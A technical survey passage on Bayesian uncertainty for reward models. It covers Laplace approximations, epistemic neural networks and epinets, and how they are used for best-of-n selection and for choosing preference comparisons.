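A Bayesian linear head has an exact posterior only when the labels are numerical ratings, and it ignores uncertainty about the features. A Laplace approximation also works with comparisons and success marks, and it can cover every weight in a network. Chu and Ghahramani applied it to the scores of a Gaussian process. For a reward network, the approximation is a Gaussian over the weights, centered on the values that ordinary training found.

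### From trained weights to a variance

Let $\theta$ be the vector of the network's weights and $r_\theta(\tau)$ its score for episode $\tau$. With the prior $\theta\sim\mathcal N(\mathbf 0,\alpha^{-1}I)$, training with weight decay minimizes

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$, so the trained weights $\hat\theta$ are its mode. Close to the mode, a second-order expansion gives

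$$L(\theta)\approx L(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat\theta$. There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is $\mathcal N(\hat\theta,H^{-1})$. A weight has a small variance if changing it, even with the other weights free to adjust, makes the loss rise steeply.

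The remaining step turns uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about scores. With $g(\tau)$ for the gradient of the score with respect to the weights at $\hat\theta$,

$$r_\theta(\tau)\approx r_{\hat\theta}(\tau)+g(\tau)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad \operatorname{Var}\big(r(\tau)\mid D\big)\approx g(\tau)^\top H^{-1}g(\tau).$$

On a linear head the gradient is just the feature vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the variance has the same form as with numerical ratings.

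Running the original network with weights drawn from the Gaussian can fail badly. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) explains why. Most software leaves the network's own second derivatives out of $H$, because they take too long to compute and can give negative variances. This amounts to linearizing the network, so the resulting Gaussian suits only the linearized version. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trained network was right 80.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 21.7% when the original network used sampled weights, but was 81.4% when the linearized network used the same Gaussian.

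The main attraction is that all of this happens after training. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, point out that it works even on a network downloaded from elsewhere. The mean score of each episode stays exactly what the network predicted, so adding the variance can't make the scores worse. In their timing tests the approximation added almost nothing to training and prediction, whereas ensembles and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long as a single network. (Anyone coding the method from the paper should add the prior precision $\alpha$ in $H$. The printed formula subtracts it.)

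### How much one comparison adds

For comparisons on a linear head, $H$ has an exact formula. Let $\mathbf d_i=\phi(A_i)-\phi(B_i)$ be the difference between the features of the two episodes in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ the fitted probability that the expert prefers $A_i$. With the Bradley-Terry model and $\beta=1$,

$$H=\alpha I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf d_i\mathbf d_i^\top .$$

The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the slope of the logistic function at the fitted margin, the difference between the two scores. It is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 at a margin of 2 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. At a margin of 4, the model already gives the expert's choice a probability of 98%. Nearly all plausible network parameters predict that choice, so observing it rules out very few of them.

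Suppose the model assigns a fixed 4 points to racking the cup, and its prior on the weight for a fallen wine glass has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expert then answers ten comparisons between an episode with a fallen glass and one without.

| Ten comparisons | Expert's answers | Weight for a fallen glass |
|---|---|---|
| Only the episode with the fallen glass racks the cup | The racked cup wins all ten | 0.15 ± 0.93 |
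| Both episodes rack the cup | The upright glass wins all ten | −1.63 ± 0.65 |
| Both episodes rack the cup | Five each | 0.00 ± 0.53 |

The ten answers in the first row provide almost no information about the glass, because the cup determines the outcome of every comparison. Showing the expert pairs that are otherwise equally good would reveal what they think of broken glasses. The exact posterior in the second row is −1.71 ± 0.66, so the Gaussian approximation is accurate there.

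Some implementations leave out the weights and so give every comparison a weight of 1. *RewardUQ* does this, following earlier work, because the weights depend on the current fit and each new label would require recomputing the whole sum. At a margin of 4, a weight of 1 is 57 times the correct weight, and using it would shrink the first row's standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.30. With 50 comparisons, recomputing the sum takes a fraction of a second, so there is no reason to accept this error.

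The formula also shows which comparison to request next. A new pair with feature difference $\mathbf d$ and preference probability $p$ raises $\log|H|$, a measure of how much the model knows about all its weights, by

$$\log\!\big(1+p(1-p)\,\mathbf d^\top H^{-1}\mathbf d\big).$$

A good pair to label is close to a tie and differs in features whose weights are uncertain. Two copies of one episode are a perfect tie, but their feature difference is $\mathbf d=\mathbf 0$, so labeling them gives no information about the weights. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects this kind of selection for language-model rewards to classical experimental design, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes it as more principled than earlier heuristics. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection rule on the intuition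 that near-ties are the most informative pairs, and derives a guarantee on the number of labels needed.

### Which weights, and how much of the curvature

The matrix $H$ has one row and one column per weight, so it is enormous for a whole network. One way to reduce storage is to give a posterior only to some weights, such as those of the last layer or of low-rank adapters, which add a trainable product of two thin matrices to a layer's fixed weight matrix. The other is to simplify $H$. A diagonal approximation omits all correlations between weights. A Kronecker-factored approximation omits correlations between layers and approximates the curvature within each layer as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The table shows how many numbers each option stores.

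| Weights with a posterior | Number of weights | Full | Kronecker-factored | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer with 512 features | 512 | 262,000 | 262,000 | 512 |
| Rank-8 adapter on a 512 × 512 layer | 8,192 | 67 million | 524,000 | 8,192 |
| All of that layer | 262,144 | 69 billion | 524,000 | 262,144 |

Daxberger and colleagues compared most of these combinations on image classification. Fuller descriptions of the curvature generally worked better. Kronecker factors were a good compromise, but diagonal curvature was so much worse that they advise against it. For networks that were already trained, a posterior over the last layer required much less computation than one over all the weights, and it usually performed better because the larger posterior made the predictions too uncertain. Their software therefore uses the last layer with Kronecker factors by default. For a reward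 head, full curvature is the better choice because, with a single output, it takes no more memory than Kronecker factors.

Diagonal curvature is particularly bad for reward models. In the earlier wine-glass example, every rated episode had both a cup on the rack and a gripper above it, so the ratings fixed the sum of those two weights but not how to divide it. The hovering episode, which has only the gripper, scored 0.50 ± 0.71. With a diagonal $H$ it scores 0.50 ± 0.10, because the approximation discards the correlation between the two weights that had kept the uncertainty large.

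With few labels, a Laplace approximation can use the full curvature of every weight. Immer and colleagues show that the linearized network is a Gaussian process with kernel $\alpha^{-1}g(\tau)^\top g(\tau')$. For 50 comparisons, the computation therefore needs only a 50 × 50 matrix of inner products between gradient differences, though scoring an archive requires a gradient for every episode. On CIFAR-10, they built the Gaussian process from 3,200 training images and measured an expected calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.084 for Kronecker factors and 0.066 for the original network. They attribute the improvement to the full covariance.

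Better uncertainty estimates did not always improve predictions. Immer and colleagues' full-curvature version had a better held-out log-likelihood than the plain trained network on three of eight small classification datasets and a worse one on the other five. On a digit-recognition task, its log-likelihood was much worse (−0.250, against −0.094 for the plain network).

### Where the Gaussian goes wrong

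A Laplace approximation describes the posterior around a single mode. This is enough for a linear head trained on comparisons, because the loss is convex and has only one minimum, but the loss for a whole network can have many. The network might reward the cup's position at one minimum and the gripper's position at another, and the second can't be detected from the curvature around the first.

It is unclear how much a Laplace approximation loses in practice by covering only one mode. On images from unfamiliar datasets, the average confidence of Daxberger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 76% to 69% with the default approximation and to 56% with their most robust version. An ensemble, whose members can settle in different modes, averaged 65%. But finding doubtful episodes depends on ranking unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones, and confidence can fall on both without improving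 that ranking. The chance of ranking such a pair of images correctly rose only from 92.1% to 92.2% with the default approximation and 92.4% with the robust one, and to 94.0% with the ensemble. On five datasets with realistic changes, such as tissue images from new hospitals, the last-layer approximation was much better calibrated than a single network and competitive with ensembles. However, it was also only competitive with temperature scaling, which rescales all predictions without accounting for whether an input is unfamiliar. In control tasks, Zhou and Biyik's subspace method matched or beat a Laplace baseline although it also keeps a single Gaussian, so having one mode can't fully explain weak results there.

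A second assumption is that training has reached the mode. People often stop early to avoid overfitting, or train without weight decay, and the second habit is worse with comparisons. If some set of weights ranks every labeled pair correctly, as is likely with 50 comparisons and thousands of weights, scaling those weights up always improves the fit. Without a prior there is then no mode, and both the score and its uncertainty depend on when training stops. Suppose the expert prefers A to B ten times, A and B differ by 1 in a single feature, and the user adds a prior precision of 1 only after training. If training stops at a margin of 2, the difference between the scores is 2 ± 0.70. If it stops at a margin of 6, the logistic weights are almost zero and the difference is 6 ± 0.99.

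Immer and colleagues' remedy is to linearize the network where training stopped and then find the exact mode of the linearized model, which is a convex problem. They used this refinement only on small problems because it requires the gradients for all the data, but a set of 50 labels is small enough. A version that also replaced the Laplace approximation with variational inference improved the log-likelihood from −0.250 to −0.150 on the digit task but worsened it from −0.86 to −0.98 on a glass-classification task.

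The prior precision $\alpha$ matters most when labels are few. Directions that no label covers keep their prior variance, so dividing $\alpha$ by 100 multiplies the standard deviation there by 10. A wide prior also makes the Laplace approximation less accurate, because it lengthens the posterior's tail, which a Gaussian can't represent. Suppose the expert prefers A to B once. If the prior standard deviation of the score difference is 1, the approximation gives a 33% chance that B is better, and the exact posterior gives 32%. If the prior standard deviation is 10, the approximation gives 24% and the exact posterior gives 5%.

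The same expansion gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood, so a user can choose $\alpha$ without held-out labels:

$$\log p(D\mid\alpha)\approx\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid\hat\theta)-\frac\alpha2\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2-\frac12\log\left|\frac{H}{\alpha}\right| .$$

*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that Kronecker factors need decomposing only once, after which each new value of the prior precision $\alpha$ takes work proportional only to the number of weights. But changing $\alpha$ after training moves the mode, so the network needs refitting or at least Immer and colleagues' refinement. Fifty labels may also be too few to distinguish between a wide range of $\alpha$ values, as with kernel settings.

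### Penalizing uncertainty in best-of-n selection

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to adapter weights in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2024), because fine-tuned language models become overconfident, especially after training on small datasets. They found that it improved calibration considerably. The same group ran the first full test on language-model rewards in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024).

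The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model, trained on human preferences, in place of a human judge. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the gold model selected the better one. A 70-million-parameter proxy reward model then learned from these choices through rank-8 adapters. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the policy generated 12,500 answers. Best-of-$n$ selection takes $n$ of them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As $n$ grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer the proxy overrates.

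Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward before selecting. With $\Lambda$ for the Laplace variance, they tried

$$r-k\sqrt{\Lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r-k\Lambda .$$

Without a penalty, the gold score rose with $n$ at first and then fell when $n$ became very large. Either penalty improved the gold scores considerably, with the greatest effect at large $n$. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller $n$. With $k$ between 10 and 30, the standard-deviation penalty lost more of its benefit than the variance penalty did. An extended version of the paper reports gains over both the single model and ensembles, and a further gain from applying the Laplace approximation to an ensemble. This further gain is plausible because each Gaussian covers the neighborhood of one mode and the ensemble supplies several.

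The experiment tests whether the variance is larger for overrated answers, not whether it is calibrated. If every variance were four times too large, dividing $k$ by four would give the same selections under the variance penalty. The paper also compares values of $k$ by their gold scores, which someone with only a small set of human labels couldn't do. The proxy's training settings list a weight decay of zero, so its weights were not the mode under any Gaussian prior.

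According to the extended version's conclusion, the method also worked in reinforcement learning, where it achieved the highest gold reward without the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. The conclusion gives no figures, and the appendix lists settings only for supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, although it is supposed to cover the reinforcement-learning experiments too. The appendix also includes a sample answer from an over-optimized language model, which keeps repeating "ensure integrity and quality" and has a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. The sample illustrates over-optimization but doesn't show whether the Laplace penalty solves it. Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-$n$ selection because training can push the policy toward the proxy's errors, while selection only chooses among answers from a fixed policy.

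### Choosing which answers to compare

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the variance to choose which pairs of answers to have labeled. It computes the exact $H$ for the roughly 512 weights in the last layer of a 70-million-parameter reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes several candidate answers, and the method draws a score for each from the posterior. It takes the highest-scoring answer as the first of the pair, then picks the second by a weighted mix of its predicted strength and the uncertainty about which of the two would win.

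PairRM, another reward model, labeled the comparisons in place of a human annotator. The table shows how often the trained reward model made the same choice as PairRM on new comparisons. Random guessing scores 50%.

| How the rival was chosen | 1,400 comparisons, mean of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Predicted strength only | 59.3% | 63.5% |
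| Both answers chosen at random | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every version beat random pairs, but the results are little evidence of the quality of the Laplace variance. The best version in the larger experiment used the variance least, only in the draw that picks the first answer. The random baseline got worse with two and a half times as many labels, which suggests a lot of variation between runs. Cercola and colleagues also retrained about six million weights in the last two layers every 200 comparisons, while the posterior covered only the 512 weights in the head. They did not compare against an ensemble, and they left evaluation with trained policies and human raters to future work.

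Cercola and colleagues also compared the method with a Gaussian process at finding the minimum of a standard mathematical function from comparisons. In two dimensions, the method's final error was 44% lower on average over five runs. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. The implementation was probably at fault, because 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 points, and a kernel matrix of that size takes up about 14 megabytes, while the machine had 13 gigabytes. The paper presents the failure as a limit of such models, but it is no reason to avoid Gaussian processes with a few hundred labels.

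Work in 2026 has mostly used the Laplace approximation as a baseline or moved away from it. *RewardUQ* compares the last-layer version with other methods. Hong and colleagues cite the adapter-based reward models as a motivation for their own model, which learns to output a posterior directly instead of deriving one from the curvature.

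## Epistemic neural networks

A Laplace approximation describes uncertainty about a network's weights, but choosing episodes to label or discounting doubtful scores requires only uncertainty about the scores. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, therefore defined a class of models by their outputs alone. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2023.) An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input $z$, the epistemic index, and gives episode $\tau$ the score

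$$r_\theta(\tau,z),\qquad z\sim P_Z .$$

The designer chooses the reference distribution $P_Z$, often a standard Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a list. Each value of $z$ gives one complete reward function. Variation in an episode's score across values of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty about that score.

Several familiar methods can be written as epistemic neural networks. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) shows this for an ensemble, where the index picks a member.

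| Method | Index $z$ | Score for a given index |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of $K$ networks | A random whole number from 1 to $K$ | The score from network $z$ |
| Dropout, which switches off random units | A random on/off pattern | The score with those units off |
| Bayesian linear head | A standard Gaussian vector | $\phi(\tau)^\top(\mathbf m+Lz)$, where $LL^\top=V$ |

The linearized Laplace approximation is a Gaussian process. Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that every Bayesian neural network can be written as an epistemic neural network, but some epistemic neural networks do not correspond to any distribution over the original network's weights.

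Some epistemic neural networks estimate uncertainty poorly, and dropout is one example. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that dropout's distribution stays the same if every label appears twice in the data. An expert could therefore rate the same 50 episodes a hundred times without making a dropout reward model more certain.

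### Joint predictions

Suppose one coin is fair and another is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on one toss, but over several tosses only the fair coin can land on different sides.

| Coin | One head | Two heads in a row | Ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

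A prediction for several outcomes at once is a joint prediction, and a prediction for one outcome is a marginal prediction. An epistemic neural network makes a joint prediction for $n$ success marks by multiplying the probabilities under each index and then averaging over indices:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\mathbb E_{z}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\big(y_i\mid\tau_i,z\big)\Big].$$

Averaging first and multiplying afterward would treat the second coin as if it were fair.

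Two unrated hovering episodes are like two tosses of the second coin, because both are failures if the expert cares about the cup and both are successes if the expert cares about the gripper. A model that gives each episode a 50% chance of success should therefore give a 50% chance that both succeed, but a model that treats the errors as independent gives 25%. The two models make the same prediction for each individual episode, so calibration error, Brier score, held-out log-likelihood and interval coverage can't distinguish them when computed one episode at a time.

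Whether prediction errors are independent or shared matters when a policy learns from many similar episodes. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 hovering episodes, each with a predicted score of 5 ± 5. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the episodes' average score is about 0.16 points. If the errors are shared, the true average is either 0 or 10, and adding more hovering episodes doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

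Osband, Wen and colleagues prove that good marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guessing. In a simple version of their example, the goal is to guess the labels of both hovering episodes so that exactly one guess is right. Guessing one success and one failure always works, because the true labels are the same. A model that assumes independence gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance of working, so its predictions don't favor this one. By contrast, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the joint prediction has an expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\delta$ from the exact posterior's, the resulting decision loses at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ in expected reward.

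### Random prior functions

An ensemble can make joint predictions, but their quality depends on how its members disagree. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, show that the members of an ordinary ensemble of linear models don't disagree, because with weight decay they all reach the same weights from any starting point. Neural networks can converge to different minima, but nothing ensures that they differ enough where labels are missing.

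Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer address this by adding a different fixed random function to each ensemble member. Each member's trainable part learns to make the sum of the two fit the labels. Members then agree on labeled episodes and can differ elsewhere.

In the wine-glass example, the three features are a cup on the rack, a gripper above the rack and a fallen glass, and the expert has rated ten identical successes +1. One member's random prior has weights (0.3, −0.5, 1.2), so it scores a success at −0.2. Weight decay splits the 1.2 points needed to reach +1 equally between the first two weights, which become 0.9 and 0.1. A second member's prior has weights (−0.4, 0.6, −0.7), which become (0.0, 1.0, −0.7).

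| Episode | First member | Second member | Every member without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks the cup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hovers over the empty rack | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Racks the cup, knocks over the glass | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The labels don't constrain the third weight, so it keeps its random value in each member. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that, for a linear model, the trained members are exact draws from the Bayesian posterior if each member's ratings also get their own random noise. This is pathwise sampling with training in place of the kernel formula. Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee.

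Bootstrapping, which gives each member a different random selection of labels, also creates disagreement. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it added little to well-tuned random priors when label noise was uniform, but helped when some inputs had much noisier labels than others. An expert's ratings may well have this uneven noise, with consistent ratings for obvious failures and erratic ones for mediocre attempts. However, leaving out half the labels for each member made image classifiers worse, and a set of 50 ratings is already small.

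### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a benchmark for joint predictions. In each problem, a random neural network generates success-or-failure labels for points with two coordinates. A method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labels, then predicts new labels one or ten at a time. The loss is how far the method's log-likelihood falls below the log-likelihood under the true probabilities. The table averages the loss over label counts and three noise levels, and lower is better.

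| Method | Expected calibration error | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference over all weights | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel, which computes weights from an index | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
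| Markov chain Monte Carlo over weights | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble is barely better than a single network. Adding random priors (and, in some settings, bootstrapping) makes the ten actual labels about 40% more probable on average, yet this ensemble has the worst calibration error in the table, so anyone choosing a method by that measure would reject it. Markov chain Monte Carlo does best but takes orders of magnitude more computation.

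The team also tried a Gaussian process on the last-layer features of a network trained on the same labels, which amounts to a Bayesian linear head. They left it out of the comparison because it did worse than the methods above. Its weaker performance is another reason to get the features for such a head from pretraining.

Joint predictions also mattered for decisions. In a bandit problem with 1,000 actions and 50,000 rounds, methods with lower joint loss had much lower regret, while loss on single labels did not correlate significantly with regret. Both results held when the team changed the activation function or width of the networks that generated the labels.

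Osband and colleagues, however, drew their random priors from the same process that generated the true labels, so the ensemble started with an ideal prior, which nobody has for an expert's judgments. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested less convenient priors, small random convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10. With training sets of 10 to 50,000 images, these priors still improved joint predictions considerably. But they made almost no difference when the team corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes.

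### Choosing the scale of the prior

Random priors help most when labels are scarce, because the labels determine fewer of the scores. The prior scale, a multiplier on the random functions, sets how uncertain the model is about unfamiliar episodes, as the signal variance does in a Gaussian process. If the scale is near zero, the members agree too much. If it is very large, the trainable part has to cancel large random values at every labeled episode, and whatever it fails to cancel becomes an error in the scores.

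In the Neural Testbed, the scale was 3 divided by the square root of a known temperature that controls the label noise. For CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried scales of 1, 3, 10 and 30 and kept the best for each problem. *Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that smaller scales gave better marginal predictions, while joint predictions got worse when the scale was too small or too large. Tuning the scale on single held-out episodes would therefore favor too little uncertainty.

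A joint test is hard with 50 ratings, since ten held-out ratings provide only one batch of ten. Setting the scale before fitting is more practical. One can score some archived episodes with the random functions alone and adjust the multiplier until the spread is plausible, perhaps three points on a scale from 0 to 10. The multiplier sets how much the scores vary, but not how quickly they change from one episode to another. In a Gaussian process the length scale controls that directly, while in a random network it depends on the architecture and the starting weights.

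### The epinet

Training 100 copies of a large network takes too much computation for most users. Osband and colleagues designed the epinet, a small network that adds an index to an existing one. With $\mu(\tau)$ for the original network's score and $\phi$ for its last-layer features, a version for rewards is

$$r(\tau,z)=\mu(\tau)+g_\eta(\phi,z)^\top z+s\sum_{j=1}^{D}p_j(\tau)\,z_j .$$

It works as follows:

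1. The base network reads the episode once and produces $\mu(\tau)$ and $\phi$.
2. The program draws an index $z$ with $D$ entries from a standard Gaussian.
3. A small trainable network $g_\eta$ reads $\phi$ and $z$. The inner product of its output with $z$ is the learned correction.
4. The functions $p_1,\dots,p_D$ are small random networks that never change. Weighting them by $z$ and the prior scale $s$ gives the random prior for this index.
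5. In each training step, the program draws several indices, averages the loss over them, and updates $g_\eta$. It can also update the base network, but it blocks the epinet's gradients from changing the features $\phi$.

When $z=0$, both added terms vanish and only the base score remains. Step 5 uses the ordinary loss for single labels. Training with it can still produce good joint predictions because every index has its own prior function and must fit all the labels, so each index gives a consistent reward function.

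For numerical ratings, the loss for index $z$ and rating $i$ is

$$\big(r(\tau_i,z)-y_i-\sigma_n\mathbf c_i^\top z\big)^2,$$

plus weight decay. Here $\mathbf c_i$ is a random vector of length 1 that belongs to rating $i$, so each index fits a slightly different version of the ratings. Osband and colleagues prove that, with linear functions, the result approaches exact Bayesian linear regression as $D$ grows.

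Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They froze a trained classifier and added an epinet with 30 index entries and a single hidden layer of 50 units. The classifier's marginal predictions hardly changed, but its joint predictions became better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Running the epinet with 1,000 indices took less than half of the model's total computation. SNGP, the distance-preserving deep kernel, made worse joint predictions than an ensemble of ten networks.

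With high-dimensional inputs, ten random photographs have nearly independent labels, so even good joint predictions look like products of marginal ones. The test therefore used two photographs, repeated to make ten. A model does well on this test if it predicts that copies of the same photograph have the same label. Cropping and flipping the copies gave similar results, but neither version tests whether a model can detect an error shared by two different robot episodes.

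Part of the ImageNet prior takes the photograph as input instead of the frozen features. This could help with feature collapse, because two episodes with identical features can still get different prior scores. The form of the prior can also affect exploration. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) used epinets to choose training trajectories for a model that searches a grid for high rewards. On a 16 × 16 grid with a limited budget, the standard epinet did about as badly as no epinet. A version that picked one random prior network at a time, instead of using a weighted sum of them, found all four high-reward regions.

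The epinet's savings are largest when the alternative is copying the whole base network. With frozen features and 50 labels, an ensemble of small heads is also fast to train, and a Gaussian process or Bayesian linear head gives exact joint predictions for numerical ratings.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

The main reward-model studies use small heads rather than epinets. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues put ten heads on the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small language model. Each head has two hidden layers of 128 units, and the index determines which head is used. Instead of adding fixed random networks, the team penalized each head for moving away from its random starting weights.

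For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm chose two to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for the human judge. Its answers were noisy, giving the same verdict on the same pair only 62% of the time. The study compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- **Passive:** take two random responses.
- **Boltzmann:** favor responses with high scores from a single reward model, without using uncertainty.
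- **Infomax:** take the pair whose preference probability varies most across heads.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** draw one head and take its favorite response, then draw heads until one has a different favorite.

The team measured progress by having each reward model choose the best of 100 new responses and recording how often the simulated judge preferred that choice to an ordinary response. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive selection reached with 30,000. Boltzmann selection was the best method that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but it was still far behind. Infomax did very well early on and then fell far short, perhaps because it kept selecting responses that were already clearly poor. The early results are the relevant ones for someone who can collect only a small number of comparisons.

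After 40,000 comparisons, the single reward model and the ten heads had similar losses on single comparisons, but the heads had a much lower joint loss. Making the single model wider didn't help substantially, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the gain. Using more than about ten heads brought little further improvement.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to training the language model itself, a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The index runs from 0 to 100. Index 0 selects an ordinary reward head, and each of the others selects a trained head plus its own fixed random prior network. They report that these additions increase the parameter count by well under 5%. The current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the infomax rule selects for comparison the pair whose preference probability varies most across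 indices 1 to 100. The rule may work better here because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of the responses are clearly poor.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched offline training on 200,000. But the full comparison shows that the two methods differ in more than their use of uncertainty.

| Method | When the policy that writes the responses changes | How the system picks pairs |
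|---|---|---|
| Offline | Only after all labeling | At random |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 comparisons | At random |
| Online | Every 64 comparisons | At random |
| Information-directed | Every 64 comparisons | By uncertainty |

The tenfold saving is the difference between the first and last rows. It includes the benefits of labeling responses from an improving policy and of adding a small constant to the training signal, which kept online training from collapsing. Only the difference between the last two rows measures the benefit of using uncertainty. Information-directed selection is clearly ahead of online training in the curves Asghari and colleagues plot, but they don't report how many comparisons it saved. Someone with a fixed archive of robot episodes can't generate new ones from an improving policy, so at most the benefit of using uncertainty would carry over.

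A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied the training labels and computed the final win rates. The reward model was trained on real human choices, but the results don't show how well the method works when people judge inconsistently or when the reward model makes mistakes.

The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction in comparisons, with one million matching a billion offline ones. This extrapolation comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to each method's win rates and extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons in the experiment. A small error in the fitted slope would greatly change the projected reduction.

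*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses this kind of model. It puts several independent heads on a frozen language model and bounds the reward by the mean of their predictions plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

All these experiments used far more labels than a set of 50 rated episodes provides. Twenty thousand comparisons are 400 times as many, and even double Thompson sampling, which needed only a tenth of 30,000, used 60 times as many. Asghari and colleagues' system collects 64 comparisons before its first update, so with only 50, the labels would never affect its uncertainty estimates, and the random starting weights and prior networks alone would determine which pairs the expert sees.

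## Bayesian models and ensembles compared on control tasks

The language-model experiments used thousands of comparisons, but Zhou and Biyik used 68 per task, which one expert could answer in about an hour. They compared their own Bayesian method, PreferenceEKF, with an ensemble and three other ways of estimating uncertainty, then trained policies on the resulting scores.

### A Gaussian belief over 200 directions

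Their reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units. For a simulated running robot with 17 sensor readings, that makes about 5,400 weights, and a full covariance matrix over them has 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead restricts the weights $\theta$ to a subspace with 200 coordinates $z$:

$$\theta=\theta_*+Uz,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

1. The program trains the network on eight labeled comparisons for 420 steps. The final weights become $\theta_*$.
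2. It saves the weights at every second step after the first 20. A singular value decomposition of these 200 snapshots gives the columns of $U$, the directions in which training moved the weights.
3. The belief about $z$ starts with mean zero and variance 0.07 in every direction.
4. After each new comparison, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. This is a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements when the measurements depend on it nonlinearly.

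The filter treats the expert's answer $y$ (1 if the expert prefers clip A, 0 otherwise) as a measurement of the Bradley-Terry probability $\hat p$, with Gaussian noise of variance $v$. It approximates $\hat p$ as a linear function of $z$ with slope $h$, then computes

$$h=\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\nabla_z\big[R(\tau_A)-R(\tau_B)\big],\qquad g=\frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top\Sigma h+v},$$

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+g\,(y-\hat p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-g\,h^\top\Sigma .$$

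The program repeats the linear approximation five times per comparison, each time around the latest estimate. It never revisits old comparisons, so an update takes the same time no matter how many the expert has already answered. Before each update, it adds 0.0001 to every variance so that new answers can still change the belief.

The fixed noise variance distorts the updates. Setting $v=\hat p(1-\hat p)$ would give each comparison the same weight as in a Laplace approximation. Zhou and Biyik use $v=0.07$, which gives a predicted tie 3.6 times that weight and a comparison at a margin of 4 a quarter of it. If the score difference between clips A and B is 0 ± 1 and the expert prefers A, the filter moves the difference to 0.87 ± 0.79, while the exact posterior is 0.41 ± 0.91.

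The results therefore depend on the noise settings, which work much like a learning rate. With a wide starting belief and a small $v$, the fit to held-out comparisons improved for a few questions and then steadily declined. With a narrow starting belief and a large $v$, it barely improved. Zhou and Biyik searched over all three variances but ran the Laplace baseline at a single prior precision of 1,000 (a prior standard deviation of 0.03 per weight). With so few labels, the choice of prior matters a lot, so the results below are weak evidence against Laplace approximations in general.

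### Sixty-eight comparisons on twelve datasets

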